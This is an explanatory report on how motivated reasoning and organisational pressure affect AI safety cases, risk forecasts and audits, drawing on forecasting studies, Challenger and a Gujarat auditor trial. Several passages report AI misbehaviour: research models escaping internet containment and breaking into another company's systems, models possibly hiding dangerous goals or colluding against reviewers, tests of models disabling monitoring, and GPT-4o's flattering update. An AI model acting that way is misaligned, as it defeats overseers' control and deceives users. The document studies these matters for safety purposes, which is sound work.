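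### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

A company can also review its safety argument before it has a finished model to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

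OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or postpone the release. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release.

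An earlier review might meet less resistance because nobody has announced a release date yet, but this is a guess. Even then, the company has already spent money on the training run and may not want to waste it. Adding review stages also means more decisions that motivated reasoning could affect.

OpenAI had recently learned about two defeaters from actual incidents. In July, a research model got around controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI tightened its controls, but on 20 September another agent used a flaw in the training network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October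 while it looked for the cause, then added two independent barriers.

A good list of defeaters for "models in training can't reach the internet" might have included both routes. OpenAI now has several of its strongest models continually attack its containment to find other routes. It has also built a central control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it can explain the delay and is working to remove it. This delay is a good example of a clearly stated residual doubt, because a critic can ask how much damage a model could do in 35 seconds. The figure doesn't include the time it takes to decide to stop a job, which was much longer in September.

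### Asking a language model for defeaters

Companies could also use models to attack the written argument. In 2024 Usman Gohar and colleagues proposed using language models to help safety engineers find defeaters. In early tests on two systems, the models found both defeaters that experts already knew about and plausible new ones. A model can list defeaters in minutes, so a company could check every version of a safety case and have its human reviewers focus on the most important steps.

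As with other AI reviews, a long list of defeaters may still miss the most important problem. A team that wants a release could also pick twenty easy defeaters from the list, answer them all and call the review thorough. Someone outside the team should therefore choose which defeaters it must answer. People should also write their own list before seeing the AI's, as in a premortem.

Relying on one model is risky too. Anthropic used a model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and told METR the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks and found nothing to suggest they were worse than the rest. METR recommended using several different models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgments, in case one model misses something or models cooperate to hide it. Using several models matters most when the safety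 case claims that a model isn't hiding dangerous goals. If that model writes the defeaters and does have such goals, it has a reason to leave out the strongest one.

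## Giving your own estimate of AI risk

A researcher who says in an interview that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may give critics only that number, without the reasoning they could attack in a safety case. She will probably retire before any outcome shows whether it was a good estimate.

Even the outcome might reveal very little about whose estimate was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another puts it at 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first person gave that outcome an 80% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so it favours the second estimate by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to compare the estimates.

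People also use the number to infer which side someone is on. AI researchers ask each other for their "p(doom)", and a person known for a high answer may lose standing among friends by lowering it, while someone who has mocked high answers has just as much reason not to give one. If Hutmacher and colleagues are right that motivated reasoning depends mainly on relevance to a person's identity, it should be more common in these estimates than in capability evaluations or safety cases.

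### Scoring the forecasts along the way

We can score a person's forecasts for the next few years, but not their estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI and pandemics, and superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions about world events. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

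The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
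| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. Wanting AI to be harmless could explain this mistake, but so could assuming that the world changes slowly. The tournament's climate questions count against the second explanation, because the forecasters expected too much change there. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

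Wishful thinking could explain both errors, but a handful of questions on two topics isn't enough to show that. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both topics, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. They may just have had more faith in new technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute also found no significant link between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. So far, a good short-term record is a poor reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, whether high or low.

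The median of the tournament's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. A researcher whose estimate is far from everyone else's therefore has some reason to move toward the middle. But taking a median cancels only the errors that differ between people, and nearly everyone in the tournament was wrong about AI progress in the same direction.

### How far forecasts moved in 2026

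The tournament's forecasters weren't unusual in this. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored a range of predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and experts somewhat less. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

The largest errors were in mathematics. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

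Most forecasters had changed their minds only modestly by the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on two occasions nine months apart. They used a ten-level scale that puts the impact of credit cards at level 7 and that of the rise of humans at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

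The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

In November some other forecasters made much larger revisions. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher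 before 2029.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Soon afterwards, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

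The 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones, since a company could automate its own research long before AI outperforms most professionals in every office job. The institute also surveyed its panel six months before the evidence that prompted the November revisions appeared.

### New evidence or an old mistake

A large revision to a risk estimate can be an honest response to new evidence, a late correction of an earlier bias, or an overreaction. The new estimate alone doesn't show which it is, but the person's earlier forecasts and the dates of the evidence can help.

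The main new evidence in November was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The public version of METR's report omits the specific evidence for its claim that faster growth in training compute can't explain the change.

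Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which predicted the fastest progress, had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They had published their forecasts in August, so they did not choose these probabilities in hindsight. If the result is real, someone whose model gave it a very low probability should revise the model a lot.

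However, the surprise doesn't show that the August forecast was reasonable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that many of the November revisions look like people correcting an earlier failure to update. He points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace of development. He also worries that some people are now overreacting.

One way to check is to list the evidence behind a revision and when each piece became public. If most of the change comes from evidence that was available in the spring, the forecaster is correcting an old mistake. That wouldn't show motivated reasoning, since she may have had good reasons to distrust companies' claims about themselves until an outsider checked them.

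It is also hard to say which answer these forecasters wanted. Kokotajlo wrote that the new forecast made him feel fear, sadness and anger, but an early date also vindicates the scenario that made his group well known. It is somewhat reassuring that the group has published results unfavorable to that scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at only about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

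Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, turned against the November forecasts within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He argues that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, so AI would account for less of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported doing their own work up to 12 times faster with AI. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to have the latest models instead of an older one, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. From these answers, he estimates a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

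His list includes a good test of whether a forecaster responds equally to evidence in both directions. Google DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind, but it caught up in the autumn with models that scored very well. Tadepalli takes this as evidence that AI's help with research isn't yet decisive. A forecaster who moved her estimate sharply toward 2027 after METR's report should be able to say how far DeepMind's recovery moved it back, or why the recovery is irrelevant.

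A forecaster who expects next year's news to move her predicted date earlier should move it earlier now, so people often treat repeated revisions in one direction as a sign of bias. If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* notes that users of the prediction website Metaculus expected general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. But this is only two revisions, which is weak evidence of bias because two random revisions would go the same way half the time.

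### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

A long and careful discussion might reveal whether people disagree because of motivated reasoning or ignorance of the other side. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested many of them.

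Before the discussions, the researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. Participants then argued on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On the calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers were due by 2030 and would change their estimates. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes.

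| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Individual changes | 6 lowered, none raised | 5 raised, 4 lowered, 1 corrected a typing error |

An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the discussion explains little of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a point under debate,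 which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

Few of the short-term questions explained much of the disagreement. One of those that explained the most was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic.

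The two groups also agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at most economically important mental work by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or wellbeing, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

They disagreed mostly about how fast change would come and what kind of argument to trust. The median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group's starting point was that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

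### What the lack of agreement implies

The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's views probably does not explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible cause. But honest people with different starting assumptions could also have continued to disagree, because learning that someone finds an argument convincing is much weaker evidence than learning a new fact about the world.

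For each group, a very informative question was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that people trust their group's judgment and assume its members would change their minds only for a good reason. But group loyalty may have mattered, since a person who follows her friends to stay in their good graces would answer the same way.

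The researchers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, and the participants knew which camp they were in. One said he was "technically" in the sceptical camp, although he considered himself concerned about the risk. Such a label could make it harder to change sides. To measure the effect of wishes, researchers could instead adapt the capital punishment experiment and show both groups the same study of AI behaviour, with its result reversed for randomly chosen participants.

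As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with new participants. The original team published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast into disagreements about definitions, facts, causes and morals. This can show what two people disagree about, but not whether either wanted to disagree. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to help opposing scientists with a dispute in psychology, but nobody seems to have tried that on AI risk.

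It is also fairly normal for opponents' views to move only slightly closer. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars in other fields who had worked with an opponent said it had changed someone's beliefs, 24% said it had changed no one's, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either.

### A gap between groups doesn't prove bias

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares the company's staff with the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

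The staff have a stake in the company's success, so someone could conclude that they believe what suits them. But they also see unreleased models that the public doesn't, and the job may attract people who already hold the belief. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to join the companies that use them. If so, the job didn't cause their optimism.

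Even a proven motive wouldn't show that the staff are wrong. AI company leaders have obvious reasons to predict fast progress, but in Todd's comparison their forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters. By 2030 it should be clear which group's forecasts about Nobel-level discoveries were closer. Surveying people just before and just after they join an AI company would help separate selection from the effect of the job.

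### Paying for accuracy and keeping score

People may exaggerate their beliefs to support their side, and paying them for honest answers seems to reduce this. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues offered Americans small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics and for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, so part of the gap probably came from people cheering for their party.

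Paying people for accuracy reduces bias less when they believe their biased answers. Thaler's participants and the students in the lawsuit experiment could earn rewards for accuracy, but both groups still showed a clear bias.

Larger rewards may not solve this. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi for four common reasoning errors, including anchoring. Very high payments made the students spend 40% longer on the problems but improved their answers only slightly or not at all. These errors didn't involve wanting a particular answer, so the study tells us more about the limits of extra effort than about whether payment reduces motivated reasoning.

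Paying people for accuracy also can't work directly for estimates of extinction risk, because only someone who bets on survival could collect the winnings. The reward would favour low estimates whatever the true risk. A researcher could instead pay people for predicting what a respected panel will say, but this would reward them for copying the panel's biases.

For questions whose answers will become known, a scoring rule should reward forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score does this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For the mathematics gold medal, which happened, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% would score about 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would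 have scored 0.25.

Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 10% chance and says 10%, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If she says 30% to sound alarmed, it worsens to 0.13, and if she says 1% to sound calm, it worsens to about 0.098. But if her wishes have already changed what she believes, she will honestly report the biased belief, and only a run of bad scores can alert her to it.

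### Training and full distributions

Training helps somewhat with forecasting in general. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues, reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Most of the questions were about world politics, where few participants had a personal stake. Superforecasters also badly underestimated AI, despite their excellent forecasting skills.

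Asking people for a full distribution, meaning a probability for every possible outcome, usually made them more overconfident in the ten studies reported in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Beidi Hu and Joseph Simmons, 2023). This was apparently because writing out a distribution reinforced what people already believed. The studies used predictions about sports games and other people's preferences. Hu and Simmons had expected the method to reduce overconfidence, and it seems sensible because it makes people think about outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

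A full distribution is still useful to other people. A researcher who says only "around 2035" can claim she was right if the event happens on almost any nearby date. If she gives a 10% chance to each of ten periods, readers can score her forecast and see what she nearly ruled out. Because Todd published ranges, for example, he could report that three outcomes had fallen inside them and that two of his forecasts had been much too slow. A researcher should therefore write out the distribution as a record, but shouldn't take the extra confidence she feels afterwards as a sign that she has become more accurate.

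### Writing down both answers in advance

A researcher can also say in advance how an upcoming result would change her estimate. This applies preregistration to a belief, and it works even if nobody ever learns whether the estimate was right.

Suppose she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Next month, a laboratory will publish a test of whether its models try to disable their monitoring when they have the chance. She thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing this behaviour if the risk is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her two possible answers are:

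- If the behaviour appears: (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%
- If it doesn't appear: (0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76 = about 5%

The behaviour has a 24% chance of appearing, and the average of the two answers, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly 10%. It has to be, because she can't expect in advance that the test will make her more worried or less. But she will lower her estimate about three times as often as she raises it, since the increase is about three times as large as the decrease. Several small revisions in the same direction can therefore be honest, and anyone checking for bias should consider their size as well as their direction.

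Writing down both answers shows whether a person would change her estimate in only one direction. She might raise it to 25% if the behaviour appears but dismiss a clean result because the model could have been hiding its intentions. If she thinks a clean result is no evidence about the risk, she can't treat a bad result as much evidence either. Someone else might find a clean result reassuring but dismiss a bad one as an artificial laboratory trick.

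These habits compound quickly. If ten independent tests like this one are run and the risk isn't real, about two will show the behaviour anyway. Someone who starts at 10% and counts every result will fall to about 0.4%, while someone who counts only the alarming ones will rise to 50%. If the risk is real, about six of the ten will show the behaviour. Counting every result will then raise the estimate to about 84%, while counting only the reassuring ones will lower it to 0.7%.

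Participants in the adversarial collaboration used a version of this method when they estimated the risk of catastrophe assuming that a particular event happened by 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has done something looser by himself. In August 2025, he recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year. He wrote that this might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by then. Progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate but without any very large jumps, and he revised his timelines accordingly.

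A researcher can still keep her estimate close to the number she prefers by choosing probabilities that barely change it. If she says the behaviour has a 50% chance of appearing when the risk is real and a 45% chance when it isn't, her estimate will move only to 11% if the behaviour appears and 9% if it doesn't. But she has to state both probabilities, so a colleague who thinks the test is more informative can ask her to justify them.

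The wording of the event matters too. The participants in 2023 asked whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. In 2026, METR found that AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it very hard to shut down. A worried reader could count that as a yes, while an unworried one could count it as a no. Before the result arrives, the researcher should name someone who doesn't share her view to decide whether it counts.

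## What organizational pressure does to each procedure

Suppose an engineer thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing serious harm in its first year, and her company has promised to delay the release of any model whose risk is above 3%. Almost everyone she works with wants the release. She may go back over the evidence and sincerely settle on 2%. She may still believe 5% but say nothing. Or she may say 5%, and the people in charge may release the model anyway.

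The model is released in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. Consider-the-opposite and other instructions to individuals can help only if her private judgment has shifted. If she is keeping quiet, she needs a safe way to say what she already thinks, such as the silent writing in a premortem. If her managers overrule her, thinking more clearly won't change their decision. Only a binding rule, or somebody with power over the managers, can stop the release.

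Managers sometimes overrule an engineer for good reasons. They may know something she doesn't, or think the benefits justify a 5% risk. Pressure can also push people towards alarm. Someone who works for a group that campaigns against AI may doubt that a frightening test result means much, and then talk herself out of the doubt, hide it, or watch her colleagues publish the result anyway.

### Working for one side

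Professional auditors are more lenient toward a company's accounts when they imagine working for it, as Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at a large American firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Auditors in the company's group approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor's group.

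That difference is modest (p = 0.037), but the experiment put very little pressure on anyone, since the clients were imaginary and nobody had to defend an answer. The auditors also had reason to be wary, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

In a second experiment, 112 people played buyers and sellers of a fictional company, or agents advising them. After advising their clients, the 56 agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to the $14 million that a panel of finance and accounting professors had settled on. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, so they apparently believed much of what they had told their clients.

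The agents knew that their roles had affected their estimates, but they underestimated the effect. Sellers' agents thought the role had raised their estimates by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, these perceived effects account for about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap.

Changing how the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Agents paid a flat fee were biased too, and so were agents in a third experiment who never met their clients. A company therefore can't assume that its safety staff will be impartial just because their bonuses don't depend on the release. But each combination of role and payment had only nine or ten agents, and the sums were small, so the experiment is weak evidence about staff whose shares could make them rich.

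In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call their account of how conflicts of interest compromise professionals "moral seduction", because people often don't notice how far they have been compromised.

### Answering to an audience

A common response to bad judgment is to make people answer for it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how this affects people's thinking by asking 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to defend them to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half did so afterwards.

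People who knew what their audience thought shifted their own views toward it. People who didn't know, and hadn't yet taken a position, thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already committed to a position mostly looked for reasons they were right.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability makes people more self-critical only in fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also know the subject, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and ask more about how people reached the judgment than what they concluded. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't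 improve judgment.

An engineer writing a safety case works under few of these conditions. She knows what her managers hope to read, and she may have defended the same conclusion about the previous model. In a simulated meeting with employees of several advertising agencies, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead even experienced staff to emphasise information that suited the people they answered to over the most accurate information. A company could help by telling the engineer, before testing starts, that an outsider whose views she doesn't know will question her methods.

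Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn American intelligence agencies that judging people on their methods can turn into a ritual for impressing superiors. Judging people on results invites manipulation. At the food company Heinz, managers who were paid bonuses for rising profits changed the dates of shipments to make profits rise steadily. A forecaster can similarly improve her average score by adding easy questions.

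Experiments don't clearly show whether it is better to hold people accountable for their results or for their process. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, people made simulated investments for someone else. Expecting to explain the result made them more self-serving, while expecting to explain the process made them less so. But in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, neither kind of accountability had a significant effect on people's moral judgments.

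Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability may change which mistakes people make without making them any better at the task. Suppose an evaluator assesses 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. She flags 7 of the dangerous ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. After a public scandal over a missed danger, she flags anything doubtful and catches 9 of the 10, but she also flags 27 harmless models. By the standard measure of discrimination, she is no better than before at telling dangerous models from harmless ones. If her employer instead punishes false alarms, she can go back to flagging fewer models and missing three dangerous ones.

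### Declaring the conflict

Companies often deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. A safety report might state, for example, that its writers own shares in the developer. But *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports that readers generally discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure can also make the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate more to make up for the discount they expect, or feel free to exaggerate because they have given fair warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found evidence for both explanations.

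Some later experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. That objection matters for safety reports, whose writers probably believe what they say. For any report, reassuring or alarming, readers should still know who paid for it, but they can't work out from a disclosure how far to adjust the report's figures.

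### The night before the *Challenger* launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would stiffen in the cold. They wanted to wait until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), as it had been at the coldest previous launch, and the forecast was far below that.

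NASA managers on the conference call objected strongly, and Thiokol's team asked for a break to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

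Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, who then fell silent. The people who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the dispute. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Lund may also have sincerely changed his mind during the break, which would be motivated reasoning, but the record can't show what he privately believed.

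A premortem that evening would probably have produced the objection that the engineers had already made. The engineers needed a way to reach the people with the final say. A temperature limit set months earlier might also have helped. One NASA manager complained that the eve of a launch was a bad time to create a new launch rule. His complaint was reasonable, but it was a poor reason to ignore the danger.

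*Challenger* is famous because the engineers were right. Before successful launches, engineers must also have raised many fears that turned out to be groundless, so one disaster can't show how often managers are wrong to overrule them.

A much milder AI example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it released the update because its formal evaluations and trials with users looked good. It withdrew the update within days and said that releasing it had been the wrong call. This doesn't prove that commercial pressure decided the matter, because preferring measurements to a vague impression is often sensible.

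Silence about safety disputes is harder to document. In 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. The agreements could have discouraged former employees from describing safety disputes, but nobody knows how many of them had been involved in one.

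### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to protect a judgment from pressure comes from a randomized trial of pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Heavily polluting plants there have to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, and they used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on the two-year trial, which tested a different system in collaboration with the state regulator.

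Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of the measurements they reported. This happened even though the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, let an audit firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could bar an auditor who filed false reports.

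The sample had 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system, and the researchers changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
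4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with independent readings. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the surprise visits found that 41% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, which let them pass without looking suspiciously clean, while the surprise visits found readings in that range at 19% of plants.

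| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors put just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that backchecks put just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

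The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system, mainly because the worst polluters had cut back. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from auditors who reported honestly. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the gap in average pollution came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

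Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. Duflo and colleagues think some of the changes would do little alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

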